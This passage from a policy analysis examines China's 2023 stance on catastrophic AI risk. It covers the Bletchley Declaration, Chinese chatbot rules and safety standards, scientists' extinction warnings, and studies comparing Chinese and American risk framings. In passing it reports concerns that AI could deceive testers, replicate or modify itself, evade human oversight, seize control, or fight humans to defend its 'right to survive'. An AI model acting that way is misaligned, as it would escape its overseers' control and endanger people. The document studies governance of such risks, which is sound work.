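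In 2021, Huang writes, China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned its own practices. If Beijing would sign a non-binding text that its police contradicted every day, it could easily sign one about a danger that had not yet arrived. China may still have been sincere at Bletchley, but insincerity would not have stopped it from signing.

The signature is much better evidence of what Beijing would let other governments attribute to it than of what it believed. Before November 2023, Chinese diplomats had spoken of unpredictable risks and of AI as a runaway horse. The Declaration China signed that month says that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Foreign negotiators can quote that sentence to Chinese officials, who will find it hard to dismiss the danger as a Western invention, whatever they privately think of it.

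## Domestic rules and scientific advice in 2023

The Declaration committed China to almost nothing. In the same months, Chinese regulators were writing domestic rules that companies and laboratories would have to spend money to follow, so those rules are better evidence of which AI dangers the state thought worth the expense of preventing. Most of the rules concerned what chatbots might tell the public. Meanwhile, some of China's most senior scientists, including members of a committee that advised the government, were warning that AI might end humanity.

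### What the Party leadership said

The Politburo met to discuss the economy on 28 April 2023, five weeks after the pause letter. Its readout, or official summary, had one sentence on AI, just after a passage on charging points for electric cars. China Daily's English version, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), says the leaders attached importance to developing "artificial general intelligence" and to "remaining on high alert against risks". *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the British research centre GovAI, notes that no previous Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

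Translations differed on how worried the Politburo sounded. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* describes it as "prioritizing risk prevention", while Jiang and Feng, in the South China Morning Post, describe it as only taking risk prevention into account. The Chinese text uses the same verb (重视, "attach importance to") for developing the technology and for preventing its risks, so it gives neither priority. It doesn't specify any risks. The term for general AI (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or a machine that matches human abilities, and the Politburo may have meant only the first.

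A week later Xi again treated AI as a matter of industrial policy. Pan reports in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that Xi wanted China to use AI to build a "holistic, advanced, and harm-free" industrial system. "Harm-free" translates *anquan*, which, when applied to an industrial system, most naturally means that foreigners cannot cut off its supplies.

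On 30 May, the day the extinction statement appeared, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. The commission called for better security governance of internet data and AI, and told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios in national security as a whole. This was a more serious setting than an economic meeting, and the leadership was plainly treating AI as a security matter. But the commission exists to protect the Chinese state and its political system, so the meeting is poor evidence that anyone there had humanity's survival in mind.

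Wu Zhaohui, who would represent China at Bletchley, sounded optimistic about AI when he spoke on 9 June at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. He predicted that ChatGPT would cut costs, drive growth and create new kinds of business. He added that countries or firms with an advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might dominate future development. He also welcomed "superintelligence", by which he seems to have meant a blend of human and machine abilities. CSIS translates him as saying that such forms of intelligence would create value "but also" become more disruptive. The original Chinese has "and" instead of "but also", and its word for "disruptive" reads in this context more like praise than a warning.

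Wu mentioned "opportunities and challenges", but the only harm in the published account is the shock to people who write and create for a living. The account is from a business newspaper, which may have left out remarks on safety. The academy that hosted the vice minister's optimistic remarks also hosted, according to Sheehan, a full day of discussion that month between leading Chinese and Western computer scientists who were worried about frontier AI safety.

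### The rules for public chatbots

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued the first of the year's main rules with six other agencies, including Wu's ministry. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. They require companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, or that harms the nation's image. Companies must also take steps to prevent discrimination, protect personal information, respect intellectual property and make their models' answers more accurate. A company that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities.

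These duties concern content, privacy and discrimination. None of the 24 articles deals with a model that resists correction or helps someone make a weapon, although a general ban on content that endangers national security might cover help with weapons. Article 2 also exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train the world's most powerful model and have no duties under the measures until it opened the service to users. This exemption makes sense if the danger is what people read, but people worried about loss of control want oversight to begin earlier, because a model might become dangerous during training or testing.

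According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the regulators' stricter April draft would have made companies ensure that training data and generated content were true and accurate, a standard that chatbots may be unable to meet. Scholars and companies objected that such demands could stifle the industry. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and commits to giving equal weight to development and security. It kept the ban on subversive content, so regulators would relax a safety rule for the sake of development, but only when it did not affect political control.

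Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council in July that China's new rules were among several national policies that relied on testing AI systems. China does require testing. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the authorities run their own tests before they license a model for public use, in addition to those that developers must run. Beijing thus had a legal power over its companies that the voluntary testing plan at Bletchley did not give to any government, but it used this power mainly to check for forbidden speech.

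### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

On 11 October, a week before Xi announced the Initiative, the standards committee known as TC260 published a draft that showed what such an assessment would involve. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists 31 risks in five classes:

- eight kinds of content that violate socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the system
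- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including theft of trade secrets
- seven violations of personal rights, including privacy
- two failings in sensitive services such as medicine or critical infrastructure, namely inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones

A company would have to draw at least 4,000 random samples from its training data and have people check them. At least 96 per cent would have to be free of all 31 risks. The company would then ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers would have to pass. The model would also have to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 300 that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history. This last requirement would prevent companies from making a chatbot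 safe by having it refuse to discuss China at all.

A pass mark of 90 per cent suits harms that are frequent and individually small. A censor can tolerate 100 bad answers in 1,000, especially if filters catch some of them later, but no one would accept that failure rate in a test of whether a model will copy itself to another computer or give working instructions for a biological weapon, because a single failure could be disastrous. The drafters evidently did not have such dangers in mind, and none appears on their list. Each risk involving political content or discrimination gets at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others.

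Concordia AI was more hopeful, concluding that regulators who were learning to test models for content could later test them for frontier risks. Only part of the method would transfer, because checking answers against a list of forbidden subjects takes much less skill than finding out whether a model can deceive its testers. But officials could build on their filing system, their habit of testing and their power to refuse a licence.

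### Ethics reviews of research

The third set of rules covered scientific research. Wu's ministry published them on 8 October with nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology committee, and they took effect on 1 December. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) require an institution doing ethically sensitive work in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up a review committee of at least seven people. Researchers must describe a project's risks and how they would respond to an emergency. Two thirds of the committee members present must approve the project, and the committee can later suspend or end it.

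Seven types of research need a second review by outside experts, according to Jiang in the South China Morning Post. Concordia AI identifies three that involve AI: human-machine systems that strongly affect emotions or health, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems that endanger safety or health. The last category is the closest the 2023 rules come to addressing loss of control. Concordia AI thinks this category could cover many systems, and points out that Chinese rules seldom require a review during research and development.

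The category could also cover little more than driverless cars and medical robots, because it depends on how a system is used and has no threshold of capability. An institution training a very powerful general model could argue that it was not building a decision-making system. The institution's own committee does the first review and might hesitate to stop an important project. The outside experts must consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development", wording that would let them excuse some risk in a field where China was behind.

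| | Interim measures | Draft standard | Ethics review rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2023 | In force | Draft | In force |
| What they cover | AI services open to the public | Training data and answers of those services | Research and development |
| Political content | Yes, in detail | Yes, with the most test questions | Yes, through opinion-shaping algorithms |
| Privacy and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes, through data protection and fairness |
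| Loss of control | No | No | Partly, through highly autonomous systems |

### What Chinese scientists said

Zeng Yi's briefing to the UN Security Council on 18 July was much more alarming than anything in these rules. According to the official record, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023), he said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said nobody had found a way to stop near-term AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He proposed that the Council set up a working group on both risks.

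Zeng did not think existing AI systems were close to superintelligence. He called them information-processing tools with no real understanding, and thought it irresponsible to let a chatbot say "I think". He thought a system could be dangerous without being truly intelligent, since it might exploit people without knowing what a person is. Zhang Jun thanked both him and Clark for insights that would help members understand the subject.

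By then, some Chinese scientists had also signed that spring's two open letters. Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the call for a pause, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a dean at Tsinghua University and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed May's one-sentence statement on extinction.

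The most detailed warnings came in October. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an article with 24 authors, four of them Chinese scholars, raised the possibility of an irreversible loss of control and the extinction of humanity. The four were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Zhang Ya-Qin; the technology policy scholar Xue Lan; and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. The article called on governments to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities and to make developers register them. It also asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

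Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin then joined Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell in convening a meeting at Ditchley Park, an English country house. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. According to Concordia AI, the participants agreed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, require outside audits, and agree on red lines that would require shutting down any system that crossed them. Their statement clearly meets the first two marks of acceptance, and its red lines and registration threshold come close to meeting the fourth, limits on development.

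China already had registration and security reviews, as Concordia AI points out, but they did not focus on frontier safety. The scientists were therefore asking Beijing to apply its existing system to a different danger, which would have been a smaller step for China than for countries with no such system.

The concern predated ChatGPT, and more people shared it than the few named above. In a 2021 paper on general AI, Gao Wen, who directs a major state laboratory, and Huang Tiejun warned that if a system began improving itself and left human intelligence far behind, the result would be catastrophic unless people had taken countermeasures. Logogram finds parts of the paper conceptually confused. In September 2023, researchers at Fudan University wrote that AI agents more intelligent than people might try to seize control of the world.

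The scientists also disagreed with one another. Gao Wen later described general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Huang had signed the pause letter, but came to think that the right response to more powerful AI was stronger defences. Concordia AI, the source of much of what English readers know about this debate, takes part in it too. Its staff and Gao Wen co-authored a survey of alignment research that was published two days before the Bletchley summit.

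### How advice reaches the rules

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. A real event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks debate solutions, and ministries turn some of the proposals into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan traces many provisions to academics or think tanks. For example, protections for delivery workers entered the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms after scholars and reporters described how software was endangering couriers.

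Scientists have some formal ways to take part in this process. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan judges that they often have a stronger voice than their American counterparts, because technology executives dominate the debate in the United States. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which had written the human-control clause of 2021, and Gao Qiqi and Zeng Yi were members. All three signed warnings of human extinction in 2023. The Politburo also holds study sessions where outside experts brief the leaders, and Gao Wen led one on AI in 2018. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, calls these sessions important opportunities for experts to inform the leadership.

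Some organisations also had ties to both science and the state. On 8 October the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association that works under four government departments, announced a project called Deep Alignment. It called aligning AI with human values "increasingly urgent", and planned a practical guide and tools for testing models. Its partner was a think tank that the industry ministry supervises and that had helped the Cyberspace Administration with its AI projects. People who advised the regulators had therefore taken up frontier safety, though only as a research programme.

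Even so, a scientist's signature did not represent the government's position. Xue did not sign as chair of the committee, which in any case could not bind the ministry. The Cyberspace Administration, rather than the science ministry, led the drafting of the AI rules and brought in outside experts as needed. The scientists who feared loss of control had their best access to the science ministry, which probably helps explain why that ministry's ethics rules mention highly autonomous systems and the rules on chatbots do not.

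### Did officials clear the warnings?

There is no public evidence that officials approved these warnings, or arranged them to make China look responsible. It is possible, and Logogram accepts that prominent Chinese figures sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But the scientists also expressed much of their worry in Chinese, in speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, which makes it less likely that the warnings were meant to deceive foreigners. Logogram adds that experts can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view. AI risk was such a subject in 2023, since the Politburo had told everyone to guard against risks without naming any.

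The content of the warnings also makes it less likely that the government scripted them. A text written to serve Chinese diplomacy would probably have mentioned exclusive groups, technology barriers or the equal right to develop AI. Concordia AI's detailed summaries of the October article and the Ditchley statement contain none of these. They do contain requests that would have been inconvenient for Beijing, such as spending a third of research funds on safety. The evidence from Zeng's briefing is more mixed. He gave the UN the central role in governance and spoke of "a shared future for all", which is close to Xi's slogan. But he opened by calling his remarks his personal view, and the British foreign secretary, who chaired the meeting, invited him to speak.

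These experts were more likely permitted to give such warnings than instructed to. A scientist from a state academy is unlikely to have spoken of extinction in front of his own ambassador if he expected trouble for it, and a serving adviser like Xue presumably knew roughly what his ministry would tolerate. Even formal clearance would show only that officials found the message harmless or useful, not that they believed it. The experts may also have had personal motives. Logogram suspects that some want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists, and notes that Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who often warns about unsafe systems, is chief scientist of a company that sells protection for them.

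### A division inside the state

The domestic rules give little support to the view that Beijing had accepted the framing of AI as a threat to all humanity. Regulators were following what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call a logic of risk, taking precautions against harm to users and to political order. The rules on chatbots do not mention a danger to all humanity, so they do not quite show Beijing recasting the frame either. China's diplomats spoke of such a danger abroad, but officials apparently did not need to when licensing models at home.

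The evidence suggests a division mainly between the science ministry, which had begun to treat AI autonomy as a hazard, and the internet regulator, which had more power and other concerns. Scientists and the state were harder to separate, because the state employed the scientists, appointed some of them as advisers and used their committee's wording in the Initiative.

The absence of rules on loss of control in 2023 is only limited evidence that the government dismissed the scientists' warnings. A government that took them seriously might still have regulated content first, because Chinese models were behind American ones, their answers were already a problem for the censors, and the regulator had tools for dealing with content. The most detailed warnings also came two months after the interim measures took effect, too late to influence them.

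When TC260 finished the standard in February 2024, it added a sentence telling companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) advises caution towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons. Scientists had already raised these concerns, though nothing shows who proposed the addition. Companies used the document to prepare for licensing, but the committee set no test for these risks. Three months later, Bit Wise reports, the draft of a higher-ranking national standard omitted the sentence. The version that took effect in November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), kept the 31 risks and the 90 per cent pass mark.

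## What systematic studies of Chinese statements found

Individual Chinese statements from 2023 can support almost any view of what Beijing believed about AI, so several research teams have tried analysing many texts together with a stated method. Their results seem to conflict. One study concludes that Chinese policy treats AI safety as a matter of social stability, while another finds that Chinese experts share American fears of losing control of AI. A third finds that China and the United States agree most on transparency and reliability.

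### The words around anquan

Guo and Zhang (2026) asked in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* whether the European Union, the United States and China mean the same thing by AI safety. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Initiative. They do not list the other Chinese texts, so readers cannot tell how many date from 2023.

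They used software to split the texts into words, then recorded which words appeared together within a moving window of 15 words. They linked words that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For a few essential words, such as "AI" and "safety", they also kept links based on raw counts alone. This produced a network of 50 words for each jurisdiction.

Guo and Zhang's simplest measure, degree centrality, is the share of the other words in the network that a word is linked to. Anquan has the most links of any term, to 14 of the other 49 Chinese words, which gives it a score of 0.286. Eigenvector centrality is high for words linked to other high-scoring words, and Guo and Zhang take it as a sign of the machinery through which a state governs AI. They also ranked the words that occur most distinctively near "safety" or anquan.

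| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term (degree) | high risk, 0.367 | risk, 0.388 | anquan, 0.286 |
| Most influential term (eigenvector) | conformity assessment, 0.455 | education, 0.437 | generated or synthetic content, 0.484 |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or anquan | health, 0.517 | robustness, 0.383 | stability, 0.242 |

Other close neighbours of anquan include evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) and filing (0.196), the procedure by which companies register with the authorities.

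Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things. The EU governs AI as a product that must pass certification, the United States as a system whose performance firms can improve, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it obstructs cooperation even among governments that sincerely want it. If they are right, Beijing could have signed the Declaration in good faith while thinking mainly of social order, without either accepting the shared-threat frame or deliberately recasting it.

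Much of this argument depends on the neighbour scores. For stability (*wending*), the published counts imply about 6,200 windows in the Chinese corpus. Anquan appears in 2,294 of them, or 37 per cent, and stability in 135. If the two words were unrelated, anquan would turn up in about 37 per cent of the windows that contain stability, which is 50. In fact the two words share 128 windows. The score, called normalised pointwise mutual information, combines these figures:

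score = log₂(128 ÷ 50) ÷ −log₂(128 ÷ 6,200) = 1.36 ÷ 5.60 = 0.24

The first logarithm is positive when two words appear together more often than chance predicts. Dividing it by the second gives every pair a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts.

The score rests on little evidence. Each mention of a word appears in 15 successive windows, so the 135 windows for "stability" represent only about nine mentions, and the 45 for "filing" represent about three. In the American corpus, "robustness" appears in 15 windows, apparently from a single mention, yet Guo and Zhang rely on it to argue that American policy treats safety as an engineering property. The ranking also depends on how common a word is. "Filing" occurs near *anquan* in 44 of its 45 windows, a higher proportion than "stability", but scores lower because it is rarer.

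Some mentions of stability may not be about society. Article 13 of China's 2023 rules on chatbots requires companies to provide safe, stable and continuous service, where "stable" means that the service keeps running for its users. Counting nearby words does not distinguish this use from a sentence about preventing unrest.

Guo and Zhang also call anquan a "super-node", but the word for safety has links to 14 others in each of the three networks. Anquan comes first in China only because the other Chinese words have fewer links. It also covers both safety and security, which the English networks count separately. Guo and Zhang describe anquan as a bridge between technical terms and political goals, but it scores low on their measure of bridging, which counts how often a word lies on the shortest route between two others. Anquan scores 0.051, compared with 0.298 for research and development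 and 0.286 for algorithm.

The most influential Chinese terms, such as "generated or synthetic content", "identifier", "add" and "service provider", read like rules on labelling AI-generated material. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on such labelling took effect in 2025, so this part of the network may reflect a task that regulators took up well after Bletchley. Guo and Zhang's list of Chinese terms does not include the ordinary words for "human" or "risk", although the Initiative uses both. A two- or three-sentence warning about loss of control would probably not show up in such a network.

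Guo and Zhang accept that policy texts show how officials codify governance, which may differ from what happens in practice. Their study is reasonable evidence that Chinese policy places AI safety among administrative procedures and concerns about society, but much weaker evidence that Chinese officials could not also mean by the term what the scientists meant.

### Searching for warnings

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched Chinese sources for the term for general AI, then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, company experts and senior academics likely to advise governments, and followed a similar procedure for the United States. They found that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AI systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion",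 in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability.

Some of the Chinese statements are stark. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best if humankind had never discovered uranium and radium. Fang Bingxing, who directs a national engineering laboratory for network security, warned in 2020 that AI systems might fight humans to defend their "right to survive".

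Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks were. Their method can show that some prominent people are worried, but not how many. If a country had 1,000 prominent AI experts, a search for warnings would produce a similar page of alarming quotations whether 20 or 600 of them had warned of catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin say that their approach was not meant to be systematic, and at one point they attribute fears of existential risk to an influential minority of Chinese scholars.

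Wasil and Durgin's compilation contains even less about the Chinese government. Of its seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, four come from scientists and three from the standards committee TC260. Two of the committee's passages concern forbidden content, and the third is the sentence on long-term risks that it added in February 2024. The Initiative appears only under international cooperation, where the quotations concern testing, a UN institution and access to AI. Apart from the Declaration, which they list among joint statements, they quote no Chinese government statement from 2023 that acknowledges an extreme danger.

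A newer compilation, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, has the same limitation. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, chose statements that show a Chinese wish to coordinate. The compilation includes a call by Xi to "forestall loss of control", but he made it in 2026.

### Comparing documents risk by risk

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, avoided some of this selection by choosing documents before looking at what they contained about each risk. They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, and read them line by line in the original languages. They marked each passage that named a risk or a way of governing AI, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers then independently rated how far the American and Chinese material agreed on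 each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

Researchers found strong overlap between American and Chinese documents on two risks, poor reliability and a lack of transparency for users. NIST, the American standards body, uses "reliability" to mean that a system performs as required without failing, and China's industry ministry uses the term similarly. Documents from both countries call for giving users more information about the systems they use. The overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, robustness, the difficulty of explaining what models do, and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy.

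Dangerous capabilities received a moderate rating, but the two countries think about them quite differently. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons. The American documents focus on how much a model adds to the help a weapon-maker could already get from the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of them in the United States.

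The ratings measure agreement about a risk, not how much either government worries about it. The two sides could agree on what reliability means while both regarding it as a minor problem. The Chinese quotations also came more often from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent (115 of 241) than from Party and state bodies (82). Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This was a sensible way to avoid statements made for diplomatic effect, but it excluded the Bletchley Declaration, the government text that addresses catastrophe most directly.

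*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) deals more directly with what governments require. Its researchers extracted by hand every risk named in eight government policies and 16 company policies, and sorted them into 314 detailed categories within 45 broader ones. The five Chinese regulations in the study cover 23 of the broader categories. One of these, "disrupting social order", appears in none of the study's American or European government policies, which supports Guo and Zhang's view that Chinese regulators have a distinctive concern.

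But the study also found risks that all three jurisdictions name (it reports seven but lists ten), including the unsafe autonomous operation of AI systems. Governments that all worry about AI in medicine or automated control systems are at least partly worried about the same thing, so Guo and Zhang's claim seems too strong. The shared category still falls well short of a threat to humanity, since the Chinese rules behind it concern sensitive services and highly autonomous systems rather than a model that nobody can shut down. The count also gives a risk the same weight whether a regulation devotes one clause or several pages to it.

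### Whether Chinese "AI safety" means political control

Analysts who follow Chinese policy also disagree about the word anquan. In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western researchers, including Matt Sheehan, were too quick to see their own concerns in Chinese talk of AI safety. Colville thinks the Chinese state puts political security first.

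Colville's main evidence is the standard with 31 risks, which places violations of socialist values at the top. Sample test questions, produced partly by a body involved in drafting the standard, illustrate these violations. They class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and democratization in Taiwan as a danger to national unity. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and gave stock praise of government policy. The third recommended some but also promoted the government's work.

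Colville adds that ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard. This suggests that the companies knew what the authorities meant by safety, but they may also have had other things in mind, since a company can censor its chatbot and also test whether it would help someone build a weapon. The chatbot answers confirm that China censors AI, but Sheehan does not dispute that.

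Sheehan's best contrary evidence comes from a policy decision that the Party leadership adopted in July 2024. Its passage on public safety calls for a system to oversee AI safety, listed after food, drugs and biological hazards, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan convincingly infers from this placement that *anquan* here refers to large-scale threats to the public rather than to forbidden speech. It is less clear whether the drafters meant AI escaping human control. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a later article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

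Sheehan and Singer's position is closer to Colville's than it sounds, especially on 2023. Colville, who wrote *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), had interviewed Sheehan the year before. Sheehan said then that when the Party had spoken of AI safety in the past, it had mostly meant ideology, political stability and content, and that until mid-2023 AI regulation had been a matter of managing public opinion. Sheehan and Singer also wrote in 2025 that control of political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so. They therefore disagree with Colville mostly about how much had changed since 2023 and how much weight to give non-binding documents.

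Such disputes are hard to settle because the Chinese word anquan means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) notes that Chinese computer scientists also use it for cybersecurity and the functional safety of machines. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, English readers could see that its priorities had changed, but a standard Chinese translation would use anquan in both names. The paper proposes a separate Chinese term for security, *anbaoxing* (安保性). Until writers adopt something like it, counts of anquan will combine several different concerns.

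### Different speakers, different counts

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they sampled different people and counted different things.

| Study | Chinese speakers | Period | What it counts | Fear of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Zhang | Government | 2023–2025 | Words that occur near each other | Not measured |
| Wasil and Durgin | Mainly scientists, a standards committee and diplomats | 2020–2024 | Statements chosen for their subject | Found, mainly among scientists |
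| Siddiqui and colleagues | Companies, Party and state bodies, others | Mostly 2023 to April 2024 | Agreement on each risk | "Some evidence" |
| *AIR 2024* | Regulators and two companies | Mostly 2022–2024 | Risks named in policies | Only unsafe autonomous operation |

Findings about any country can depend on which speakers a study includes. Scientists and government agencies described the danger differently in the American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, so comparing American scientists with Chinese regulators would show a much wider gap between the countries than comparing American scientists with Chinese scientists.

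None of these studies isolates the Chinese government's own view of catastrophic risk in 2023. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, come closest in their choice of speakers, since all 794 speeches they used were by Chinese diplomats. They marked each passage by theme and counted which themes appeared together with AI. Development accounted for 40 per cent of these pairings, governance for 29 per cent and security for 13 per cent. The diplomats evidently spoke of AI much more often as a benefit to share than as a threat. But the speeches date from 2024 and 2025, and the security theme includes cybersecurity and data protection as well as any larger danger.

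Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found that AI appeared alongside the theme of Western hegemony in under 2 per cent of the pairings. They quote Chinese diplomats attacking "small circles" and "decoupling" in speeches on AI, so the figure may be low only because their coding missed complaints that did not name the West. It therefore may not count against the view that Beijing recast AI risk as a complaint about containment.

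A study of 2023 would take only Chinese officials' texts from that year, record each danger they named and whom it would harm, and compare these with what the same offices had written in 2022. There would be few texts, mostly speeches and rules that several offices had approved in advance. The study could establish what the government was willing to say. When Colville asked in 2024 what China's top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan replied, "we don't really know".

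## Whether China's later actions match its 2023 statements

The Chinese government's actions after 2023 offer a separate check on its statements that year. If it accepted the warnings about AI, one would expect it to have since built institutions to keep AI under human control and put some restraint on its own laboratories. If it instead recast the warnings, one would expect it to have campaigned for access to technology, each country's right to set its own rules, and a larger role for the UN.

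China has done much of what would be expected of a government that feared AI and of one that did not, but it has not held back its own companies. Even a government that feared AI would want chips and diplomatic support from developing countries, so China's campaign for access does little to show that it was unafraid. A government without that fear might still set up a safety institute to get into meetings. Restraint is the better test, because a government that does not believe in the danger has little reason to hold back its own companies while American ones go ahead.

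### Access, sovereignty and the UN

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the equipment and skills to use AI. Basu says it connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty, both themes of the Initiative. China and Zambia also chair a group of countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on capacity-building. This is what the recasting reading predicts. But China and the United States co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the General Assembly, according to People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), so the campaign was not directed squarely against the United States.

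China did not endorse the Seoul summit's declaration in May 2024, but this is weak evidence about whether its actions match its 2023 statements, because the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session that produced the declaration.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, but WAICO would be a separate body. In Basu's account, the plan's thirteen points cover cooperation on AI safety, data standards, sustainable development and infrastructure such as data centres. Safety therefore remained part of the programme. The main change was that Beijing now proposed to found a new institution itself, whereas the 2023 Initiative had supported UN discussions about one.

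Basu thinks Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants to spread that approach abroad, as it tried to do with the internet. This argument explains the emphasis on sovereignty well but the safety provisions less well, because a government can defend censorship at home without proposing joint work on AI safety. WAICO was still a proposal when Basu wrote in May 2026. Two months later, Xi announced that it had been established in Shanghai and called it an answer to the Global South.

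The dispute over exclusive groups continued, and by August 2026 the United States and China were each recruiting members for their own organisations. That month a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives", which may well have meant WAICO. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

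China showed the same priorities in its dealings with Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which suggests the ministry saw AI partly as a security problem. But according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the two sides agreed to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, help developing countries build capacity and keep in touch on governance. The ministry's account does not mention frontier AI, catastrophe or human control. It is only two paragraphs long, so the officials may have discussed more than it records.

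### Safety bodies and frameworks

The most authoritative sign of growing concern is the Party leadership's July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety. It was an instruction to officials, so its value as evidence depends on what they built in response.

The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, apparently with government support. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account of it, based on dozens of interviews. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yao and Xue had both put their names to warnings of human extinction in 2023, so the association gave a platform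 to people who had been warning the government from outside.

The Chinese association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test frontier models. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would take on safety work at home. Some of its member institutions do test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

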